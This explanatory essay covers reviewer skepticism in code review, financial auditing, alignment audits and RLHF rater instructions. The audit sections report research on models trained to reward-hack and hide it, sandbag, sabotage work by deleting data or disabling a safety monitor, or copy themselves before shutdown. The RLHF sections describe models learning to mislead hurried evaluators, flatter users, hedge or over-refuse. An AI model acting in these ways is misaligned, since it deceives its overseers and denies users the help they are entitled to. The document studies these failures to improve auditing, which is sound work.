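Updating a model can change its sensitivity as well as its criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions mainly shifts their criterion, but Laubrock found that turning base models into assistants lowered their sensitivity to AI authorship (d′) by 0.34 on average. A company that updates its model reviewer therefore needs to measure both again.

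### Comparing models with people

People and models both report something more readily when they expect it to be common. An author's rank can also influence both. Microsoft engineers rated the same code lower when its author was given a junior title. In an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the five open-weight models flagged vulnerable code about 18 points more often when its supposed author was a new hire instead of a senior security engineer.

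Instructions that named the kind of flaw also raised hits for both human code reviewers and models, but the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The humans got credit only for identifying the planted flaw, while the models got credit for answering "vulnerable", whatever flaw they cited.

The comparison between people and models is least reliable when suspicion could change how a person works. Programmers who knew that code came from Copilot could run it, trace it and spend more effort on it. Shahriar's models had only the text and at most ten words for an explanation, so an instruction to be suspicious could do little except shift their criterion for flagging an error. Longer reasoning can help models. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two Qwen models reason at length, the false-alarm rate without any earlier exchange fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other.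 A model that can run code or open sources might also check more effectively when told to be suspicious, but these experiments didn't test that.

Models can also respond in opposite ways to the same information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ code when told that an earlier scan had marked it vulnerable than when told the scan had marked it safe, while GPT-5.2 flagged 9 points less. People differ too, but a company with twenty human reviewers gets a mixture of responses, while a company with one model applies the same quirk to every output. Some of these quirks would be very surprising in a person. One base model in Laubrock's study called 89% of chat messages AI-written when the prompt listed the two possible answers in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

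A model may misread evidence that people read correctly. In a separate experiment, people recognized the AI-written chat messages well, with an area under the curve of 0.82, or a d′ of about 1.3. The larger Gemma assistant had a d′ of −0.81, so it treated the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Warning such a model that AI messages are common would make it label more human messages as AI, and it would still flag a smaller share of the AI messages than of the human ones. Correctly labeled examples helped more. Providing 16 of them reliably raised d′ on the chat messages in 8 of 11 tests with different models and versions, although some of the assistants still did worse than chance.

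## Auditors: neutral inquiry or presumed fault

Financial auditors have long debated how suspicious to be, and their profession's rules now settle part of the question. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud big enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Auditors call the attitude they need professional skepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules, and its staff paper *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) gives the official definition: a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence.

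That definition leaves open how much doubt to start with. INTOSAI Journal's *Professional Skepticism*, an article on public-sector auditing, describes two answers. Under neutrality, the auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Under presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes some carelessness, incompetence or dishonesty unless the evidence shows otherwise. Auditors haven't agreed which is better. In signal detection theory, presumptive doubt means starting with a lower criterion. Whether it also raises sensitivity depends on what the auditor does next.

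### Where the rules presume fault

The newest rules on fraud combine the two stances. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how companies record revenue and to work out which kinds of revenue carry that risk. They must also treat managers' ability to override the company's controls as a fraud risk, whatever they think of the managers. In the rest of the audit, they must stay alert, look into inconsistent answers and investigate documents that may not be authentic.

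These are presumptions of risk, not of guilt. An auditor who presumes a risk in revenue looks harder there but still needs evidence before objecting to a figure, so the presumption works much like a directed instruction.

The revision also drops two phrases that favored trust. One referred to the auditor's past experience of the managers' honesty. IAASB staff explain that it could weaken skepticism, and they want auditors to approach each audit with fresh eyes. The other allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. That principle remains in a more general standard, so dropping it here is a smaller step toward presumptive doubt than it looks.

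A new rule forbids auditors from designing fraud tests that favor evidence for management's claims or leave out evidence against them. The rule guards against too much trust in management, but it doesn't cover the opposite mistake of collecting only what looks incriminating, which has caused problems in audits of AI models.

When auditors suspect fraud, the IAASB standard requires them to look into it rather than simply reject the accounts. They must question the appropriate level of management, assess any investigation the company has made and, unless the matter is clearly trivial, decide whether to do further tests. If they still can't tell whether fraud has distorted the accounts, they must consider what that means for their published opinion. An audit can therefore end with the question unresolved, a result that isn't available to a reviewer who can only accept or reject an output.

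### Does more skepticism make a better auditor?

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) tested which of the two stances better describes how skeptical auditors behave. They studied the judgments of 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands, in cases where the client's control environment was more or less risky. One questionnaire measured neutral skepticism, and another measured presumptive doubt by reversing a scale of trust in other people. The presumptive-doubt score better predicted skeptical judgments. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, an International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) review of such studies, concludes that both kinds of trait predict how skeptically auditors judge.

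This doesn't show that presumptive doubt makes auditors more accurate. We would expect distrustful people to make more skeptical judgments, and those judgments are better only when the skepticism is warranted. The result is also correlational, like the link between attitudes to AI and error detection, so other differences between the auditors could explain it.

An auditor's expectations can be assigned, unlike their temperament. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which professional auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical than a control group given no information about the risk, while those led to expect a moderate or high risk were more skeptical. Among senior auditors, however, those led to expect a high risk were no more skeptical than the control group. The effect of low expectations gives some support to the IAASB's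 decision to stop mentioning management's past honesty. But this experiment, too, measured only how skeptical auditors were, not whether they doubted the right things.

The evidence on instructions from a superior is more encouraging. Carpenter and Reimers (2013), in *Professional Skepticism*, varied whether the partner in charge of an audit emphasized skepticism and how strongly the case pointed to fraud. They looked at the fraud risk factors the auditors identified and the audit procedures they chose. They conclude that the partner's emphasis is critical for doing both effectively and efficiently.

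Auditors who had only become more suspicious could have listed every risk factor they could think of. Identifying the relevant ones "efficiently" suggests that they also became somewhat better at telling relevant risks from irrelevant ones. Choosing better procedures could improve this further. But spotting risk factors is an early step in an audit, and an auditor can identify the right risks and still miss the fraud.

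### Penalties for doubt that finds nothing

An audit partner may ask staff to be skeptical and then penalize them when their doubts turn up nothing. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019), Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on how evaluators judge audit staff who show an appropriate level of skepticism. Evaluators rewarded skeptical staff who found a misstatement and penalized those who didn't. The researchers also tried a way of reducing the penalty, but it failed.

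People judge decisions by their results in other fields too. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate medical decisions and gambles. The raters knew everything the decision maker had known, yet they gave higher ratings when things had turned out well. They did this even though they said, when asked, that outcomes shouldn't count. Telling supervisors to ignore outcomes may therefore do little.

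The penalty is especially harmful because auditors with good reason for doubt usually find nothing wrong. Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, says in NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021) that "most red flags have innocent explanations", and that investigating them can put audits over budget and strain relations with clients. He and his colleagues use the term "costly skepticism" for reasonable doubt that has costs but uncovers no misstatement.

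Such a penalty could raise an auditor's criterion for following up a red flag. Suppose that an auditor cares only about appraisals, and that blame for a fruitless search matters as much as praise for a successful one. The auditor then benefits from following up a red flag only if it is more likely than not to lead to a misstatement. If the blame matters three times as much, the chance has to exceed 75%. The firm might want someone to follow up a red flag with a 5% chance, which is worthwhile if a missed misstatement costs more than 20 times as much as the search.

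Rewards can make auditors more skeptical, but they can also backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, found that auditors try to avoid the risks of acting on their doubts. This makes them less sensitive to red flags and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. When a supervisor consistently rewarded costly skepticism, auditors became less averse to the risk and more skeptical. An occasional bonus probably won't have this effect if auditors expect to be blamed the next time.

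Supervisors also respond to their own superiors. A later study described by NC State surveyed audit seniors and managers about a case. They were more likely to reward appropriate skepticism that found nothing if they thought their own partner would approve. Those inclined to suspend judgment were also more likely to reward it, which favors neutrality, at least in the people evaluating the work.

### AI models with a planted fault

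An auditor of an AI model faces a problem similar to a financial auditor's, since the model may behave well under inspection and badly elsewhere. Researchers test whether auditors can find such faults by planting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process by means its developers didn't want (reward hacking) and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

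*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal what a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

The result is good evidence that people can find a hidden aim when a model has one. But Marks and colleagues included no benign models, so it doesn't show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden aim in one.

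Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with the same gap. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent instructed to identify the planted behavior. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool.

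These scores do not measure the accuracy of a real audit, because the agent lost nothing for up to nine wrong guesses, each of which would be a false accusation in a real audit. Knowing that a fault exists also makes the search easier. An auditor can keep looking until they find something, and can choose the most likely candidate after ruling out the others. In a real audit, the most likely candidate may be a harmless quirk.

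Suppose a method flags 80% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. If every model in the test is faulty, every flag is correct and the method looks excellent. But if only 50 of 1,000 models are faulty, the method flags 40 of those and 285 sound ones, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. A test must include sound models to measure how often the method flags them by mistake.

One tool in *AuditBench* altered models' internal activations to make their answers more honest, but the models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

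Other tests of automated auditors have used unaltered models for comparison. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, another agent builds tests to distinguish models with a planted behavior from models without it, so a test that gives both a bad score is useless.

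### Audits that include sound models

Two recent experiments gave human auditors both faulty and benign models, with opposite results. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they concealed their real ability on certain tests. The other three were benign, but the researchers gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

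A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activations. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They gave these overall probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
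| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the auditors flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, and wrote that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. They may have been less confident than they reported, because winning required them to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger, which encouraged exaggeration. But they also had to assign 50% or less to each benign model, so they had no reason to exaggerate about models they thought were sound.

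Yew is the clearest case of a stance creating a false alarm. It was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that only made it look larger. The auditors expected more from a larger model, so they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They were 95% sure it was hiding its ability.

An AI tool that the auditors used to read transcripts made a similar mistake with Baobab. Baobab had answered 49.9% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and the tool suggested that it might have deliberately scored close to 50% to avoid looking too weak or too strong. A much lower score would presumably have looked suspicious as well, and if almost any result counts as a sign of guilt, the results can't help auditors tell guilty models from innocent ones.

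Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions. An automated agent probed all five. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the agent's findings without knowing which models were saboteurs.

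Bowman classified all five models correctly, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flip. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models had raised some suspicion, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman looked for further clear examples of sabotage and found none.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but it was easy to miss among thousands of others. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Suspicion helped him choose what to read, and he based the verdict on what he found.

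The task was also easier than the one Taylor and colleagues set. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and one of them "fixed" a failing safety monitor by removing its ability to detect anything. Taylor's sandbagging models failed in ways that looked like honest mistakes, so the auditors had to rely on weaker clues. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, Taylor's auditors raised no false alarms on three benign models, none of which had added quirks.

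Neither experiment can give a reliable false-alarm rate. With three false alarms out of three, the true rate for that team and kind of model could be as low as about 37%. With none out of two, it could be as high as about 78%. Researchers would need about 29 sound models with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%.

### What a clean audit means

Planted faults are still valuable because they help auditors interpret an audit that finds little. Auditors can estimate the number of failures in a model's behavior by dividing the number found by the share of failures that the audit detects. If an audit finds 20 failures and detects half of all failures, there are probably about 40. If it detects a fifth, there are about 100. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when that share is unknown, an audit gives only an upper limit on how well the model behaves.

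A detection rate from one kind of planted fault may not apply to another. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the simpler of two kinds of training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted this way may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own.

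A model can also pass because it never noticed an opportunity to misbehave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model across 16 scenarios. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but some had never considered copying themselves because they hadn't realized the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores aren't evidence that they would have held back if they had understood the situation. Auditors can check for this by reading the transcripts behind a clean score, as in the report.

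### Recommendations for auditors

Auditors should presume a risk of fault when they have a specific reason to, but stay neutral about whether the fault exists. The fraud standard's treatment of revenue is a good model. For an AI system, a comparable reason might be that its training rewarded passing visible tests, which gives it an incentive to pass them without solving the underlying problem. Another is that the evidence comes from someone with a stake in the result, such as a developer's summary of its own safety tests. Presuming fault makes most sense when missing a fault would do great harm and a careful check takes little effort.

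A general presumption that the model is at fault is much harder to justify, because it doesn't tell the auditor where to look and it makes odd but harmless behavior look like proof. Before testing, auditors should write down which results would be evidence of a fault and which would be evidence against one. This would have exposed the problem with treating a score of 50% as suspicious. They should also run the same procedure on comparable models that they have good reason to think are sound, without telling the people who interpret the results which models those are.

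A suspicion then needs an independent check. In the earlier example, a method flagged 40 faulty models and 285 sound ones. If a second check confirms 80% of the faulty models and wrongly confirms 10% of the sound ones, 32 faulty and about 29 sound models remain flagged, so an accusation is now right about half the time. The second check also clears eight faulty models. But if the same quirk sets off both checks, most of the 285 false alarms could remain. This risk is real, since Baobab's double negatives also set off the tool meant to detect deception in its activations.

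Taylor and colleagues' second phase shows the value and limits of a different check, training a model on a single correct answer. The auditors did this with some of the models, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump. Cedar's did, and they correctly reversed their verdict on it. The check also lowered their suspicion of Maple. But they remained suspicious of Baobab because its score rose by 10 points on one test, even though the trusted reference model had gained as much on another. They had no time to train Yew, or to try the check on the one task where Oak was sandbagging. An auditor who runs out of time should report such a case as unresolved, as a financial auditor can.

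Finally, employers should reward auditors for a sound search that finds nothing. Because people struggle to ignore outcomes even when they try, appraisers should judge the search before learning what it found. They can ask whether the red flag justified the time, whether the chosen test could have settled the question, and whether the auditor stopped when the evidence allowed it. Rewarding every fruitless search would encourage auditors to chase trivial oddities.

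Employers of AI auditors can build both faulty and sound models for testing. They could mix a few of each into an auditor's normal work and give equal credit for catching a planted fault and for clearing a sound model on good evidence. The auditor would then have no reason to invent a fault or to fear reporting honestly that there isn't one.

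## How raters' stance enters RLHF training, and how raters should be instructed

Unlike auditors, who judge a finished model, raters help to shape the model. How much of a rater's stance gets into the model depends partly on whether the rater grades answers one at a time or chooses between two.

### Grading one answer at a time

The simplest way to use grades is to keep the outputs that a rater accepts and train the model to imitate them. In the opening example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are flawed. The trusting reviewer would keep about 840 sound outputs and 50 flawed ones, so 5.6% of the training data would contain errors. The skeptical reviewer would keep 450 sound outputs and about 7 flawed ones, or 1.5%. But the skeptic's dataset would be about half as large and would contain few sound answers that merely look odd.

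In RLHF, the developer instead trains a reward model to predict the grades. A lower criterion does less damage there than one might expect, because training favors whichever responses to a prompt have the highest predicted reward, and lowering every predicted reward by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Each reviewer also accepts sound outputs 43 percentage points more often than flawed ones, so the two reward accuracy equally.

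The criterion matters when the model can avoid making a claim. Suppose its direct answers are right 90% of the time. The trusting reviewer would accept 89% of them and the skeptic 46%. Suppose both reviewers accept 70% of vague answers, such as "the drug may lower the risk of stroke", because these contain little to reject. Training on the trusting reviewer's grades would then reward direct answers, while training on the skeptic's would reward hedging, even though both reviewers have the same d′. The 70% is an assumption, but any figure between 46% and 89% gives the same result.

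### Choosing between two answers

If raters compare two responses instead, the reward model usually assumes the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the two responses. Only their difference matters, so doubt that applies equally to both responses cancels out.

Doubt about a particular feature doesn't cancel out. Suppose raters compare three answers about the stroke trial: a correct one (the drug cut the risk by 13%), a vague one (it may have cut the risk) and a wrong one (it cut the risk by 31%). A typical rater scores them 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens when doubt lowers some or all of these scores by 1.5 points.

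| What the rater doubts | Correct preferred to vague | Vague preferred to wrong | Correct preferred to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| All three answers equally | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Any definite figure | 38% | 92% | 88% |
| Only the wrong figure, after checking | 73% | 92% | 97% |

Raters who doubt any definite figure prefer the vague answer to the correct one, so they would teach the model to hedge without making it better at choosing the right figure. Raters who check the figures would improve its choices, and they wouldn't penalize the correct answer. A company that looked only at how often raters preferred the vague answer to the wrong one couldn't distinguish the two kinds of rater, because the rate is 92% for both.

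Raters can also trust a feature of an answer, such as a confident tone. If they add 1.5 points for that tone, they prefer the wrong figure to the vague answer 62% of the time, and the model learns to sound confident.

Comparisons have a drawback too, because they don't record errors that both answers share. If both say 31%, the rater still picks one as better. A company that wants to know how often its model is wrong therefore also needs raters to grade each answer separately.

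### How a small tilt grows

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters working under stress may favor comforting answers. They haven't measured this in real raters, but their arithmetic applies to any stance that raters share.

In one of their examples, 20% of the ratings come from raters under strain, who choose a certain kind of answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. Overall preference for it rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. The gap between the two reward scores then grows by

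ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12

Next, the developer adjusts the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving too far from its original behavior. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, a model that gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the favored one about 77% of the time. OpenAI used a penalty of 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, which would multiply the odds by about 400. The true effect should be much smaller, because real training stops well short of this ideal and one reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, but the calculation shows why a 3-point tilt isn't negligible.

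Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, and that bias is harder to measure if raters in the same workplace tend to err together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Instructions are a particularly likely source of shared bias because every rater reads them.

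In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze a similar process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They show that the reward for agreeing can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. By the same logic, raters who dislike definite claims can teach a model to hedge, but only if they compare definite answers with vague ones.

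The strength of each preference also matters, because a few decisive checks can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where someone has found a glaring error. If the reward model fits these preferences exactly, the average reward for agreeing is slightly negative.

Existing reward models often favor agreement. For each of many prompts in which a user expressed a false belief, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This confirms that the bias in the reward predicts how the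 model's behavior will change, but not that raters' trusting stance caused the bias. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

### Do raters' beliefs change their choices?

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this directly, though with driving videos rather than text. They randomly assigned people to watch a self-driving car drive safely, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch no video. Everyone then chose one clip from each of 15 pairs, where one clip showed a faster drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal.

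People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious drives more than did people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 people recruited and used only the answers that participants felt extremely confident about. Still, the result fits the Bradley-Terry account. Doubt about the car's skill counts against a risky drive more than a cautious one, so it doesn't cancel when the two are compared.

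Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters with mistaken beliefs. An agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and it learned from a simulated rater who assumed that a certain share of its moves would be random. When no moves were random, the agent's average score was 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who expected half the moves to be random. When half the moves were random, the average was −7.4 with an accurate rater and −8.5 with one who expected none. Accurate beliefs usually worked best, although when 10% of moves were random, a rater who expected none did better than the accurate one.

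They recommend showing raters representative samples of what the current model does. A company that showed only the model's best work, or only its worst, would be manipulating the labels. This advice applies only partly to language models. Knowing how often a model invents citations can help a rater decide what to check, but it doesn't establish whether a particular citation is real.

How a company trains raters and words its questions also matters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short trips by a simulated vehicle. Training people to judge by a particular rule changed their choices, and rewording the question did too in some settings. But people didn't reliably follow the rule they had learned in a new setting, possibly because the task was too tiring. Raters who learn to find errors in medical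 answers may therefore need new training before reviewing legal ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed the answers would train an AI. There is much less evidence on text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey of 15 people in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning shifted average ratings by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The survey tested only two pairs of prompts, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them.

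### Training against hurried reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when training rewards whatever gets past a quick check. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' outputs before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

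The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes with the passage, far too little time to read it all. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. The researchers had already removed evaluators who did badly in training, including some who simply agreed with the model. They didn't tell the remaining evaluators which version of the model had produced an output.

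| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes on a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models barely became more accurate. The evaluators' overall error rates also rose, so any fall in false alarms didn't make up for the extra misses.

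The decline came from more convincing outputs, not from less effort by evaluators. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented better evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Some of the trained programming model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

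Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on two simple tests to stand in for human judgment, because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. When training instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, accuracy improved and far fewer of the remaining errors misled people.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' stance, but their results suggest that general suspicion would be a weak defense. A programmer who distrusts the model but can think of only four simple tests will still see the program pass all four. Distrust would help only if it led to better tests. Raters' checks should also vary, since a model can learn to pass any check that stays the same.

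### When users do the rating

Companies can also collect ratings from ordinary users, who may judge how a conversation feels more than whether the answers are right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the sycophantic versions 44.7% and 8.7%.

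The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the accurate version less respectful than all the others, although it was instructed to be respectful.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of questions with no agreed right answer, such as a four-day workweek, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The versions also differed in warmth as well as agreement, so people may have objected to the tone of the disagreement. But using ratings like these as a training reward would probably favor the ordinary version over the accurate one.

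The ratings might not make a model much more flattering, because neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would penalize the accurate version without getting better results for its users.

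### What rater guidelines say

OpenAI published part of its instructions for InstructGPT's raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It asked raters to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

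The evaluation instructions describe errors to look for, such as summaries with made-up details, but the published part doesn't specify how much raters should doubt an answer or require them to look anything up. It does warn against hedging when the facts are clear. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she didn't, rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

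Apple's more recent guidelines are stricter. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, which describes a leaked document dated January 27, 2025, a claim counts as truthful only if raters can verify it through a search or common sources. Raters score each response separately before comparing two, and the software blocks the top satisfaction score for any response that is even slightly untruthful or harmful.

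The rule on unverifiable claims sets a low criterion for rejection. It should catch some plausible fabrications, but it also penalizes true facts that are hard to find. A model trained this way might learn to stick to common knowledge. If raters marked "wrong" and "couldn't verify" separately, the company could decide later how to treat the unverified claims.

Safety rules involve the same trade-off. Apple's guidelines tell raters to penalize a potentially harmful response however helpful it is, and they include a "maybe harmful" category for borderline cases. If raters use that category freely, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper mentions this risk in its discussion of training models to refuse.

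Two newer projects give raters more help with facts. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of ratings from Nvidia, let raters use a search engine and ask them to justify their choices in writing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), raters may also consult leading AI models, under strict guidelines that depend on the task. If a rater can't decide between two responses, the project discards the pair. This avoids forcing a guess, but the reward model learns nothing from these pairs.

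Guidelines help only if raters have the time and knowledge to follow them. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper interview with a rater of Google's AI who had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google asked raters without the relevant expertise to rate the parts of a prompt they understood. Google replied that such raters can still judge style and format, and that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Having non-experts judge style is reasonable as long as nobody treats their approval as evidence that the facts are right.

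### How to instruct raters

Little of the evidence on reviewers comes from people whose ratings train language models. The table shows how directly researchers have tested the main options on these raters.

| Practice | Closest evidence | Tested on raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing raters how the model behaves | Videos of a car changed choices between drives | Yes, but not with text |
| Planting known cases, with feedback | Balanced feedback made people readier to report cancerous cells | Yes, for labels that trained image classifiers |
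| Requiring evidence for a rejection | People rejected fewer AI-extracted figures when they had to type a correction | Partly, in a data annotation task |
| Separating fault-finding from scoring | Contractors removed invented bugs from an AI critic's reports | Partly, but nobody trained a model on the result |
| Naming kinds of flaws | Developers found more security flaws | No |
| Hiding the source | Labels had mixed effects on teachers and programmers | No |
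| Mixing trusting and skeptical people | No direct test | No |

Of the options that researchers haven't tested on raters, naming flaws to look for has the best support. A company could ask one rater to check figures, another to check quotations and a third to look for important omissions, then rotate the tasks. Rotation makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same flaw, and gives the model less chance to learn a fixed set of checks.

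For everything else, the instructions should be neutral. They could read: "Check the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong. Mark it wrong if you find evidence against it, and unverified if you can't settle it. Don't mark an answer down for sounding sure or up for sounding careful." The last sentence is meant to prevent the kind of doubt that teaches a model to hedge. Raters should still reward caution when the evidence is uncertain, but treat it as a fault when the source gives a clear answer.

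A company that requires evidence from raters should ask for the supporting passage whether they accept or reject an answer, so that accepting isn't easier. This would take longer, so it makes most sense for claims where an error would be serious.

Raters who compare two models shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Labeling only one answer as AI-written could make raters doubt it more than the other. Telling them that an AI wrote both is less of a problem, because any doubt would apply to both answers. Raters also shouldn't see one another's verdicts before giving their own.

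Separating fault-finding from scoring would use a skeptic's low criterion for flagging faults while keeping the false alarms out of the training data. A skeptical rater, or an AI critic, could list everything that might be wrong, and a second person could check each item. A third person would score the answer, counting only the confirmed faults. This takes up to three people's time, so a company might reserve it for medical or legal answers.

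Mixing raters with opposite stances is cheaper but only partly effective. If half the raters take 1.5 points off any definite answer and the other half add 1.5, then in the earlier example the raters as a group prefer the correct answer to the vague one 65% of the time, compared with 73% for raters without either bias. The model would still learn to prefer the correct answer, but less strongly. If most raters lean the same way, adding a few who lean the other way won't cancel the bias.

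How a company selects raters can undermine the mix. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a rough minimum when choosing InstructGPT's raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this approach as treating raters as an extension of the designers' judgment. That makes sense if the goal is to apply the designers' standards consistently, but raters chosen this way may miss the same errors as the researchers. For factual questions, agreement with independently verified answers is a better test.

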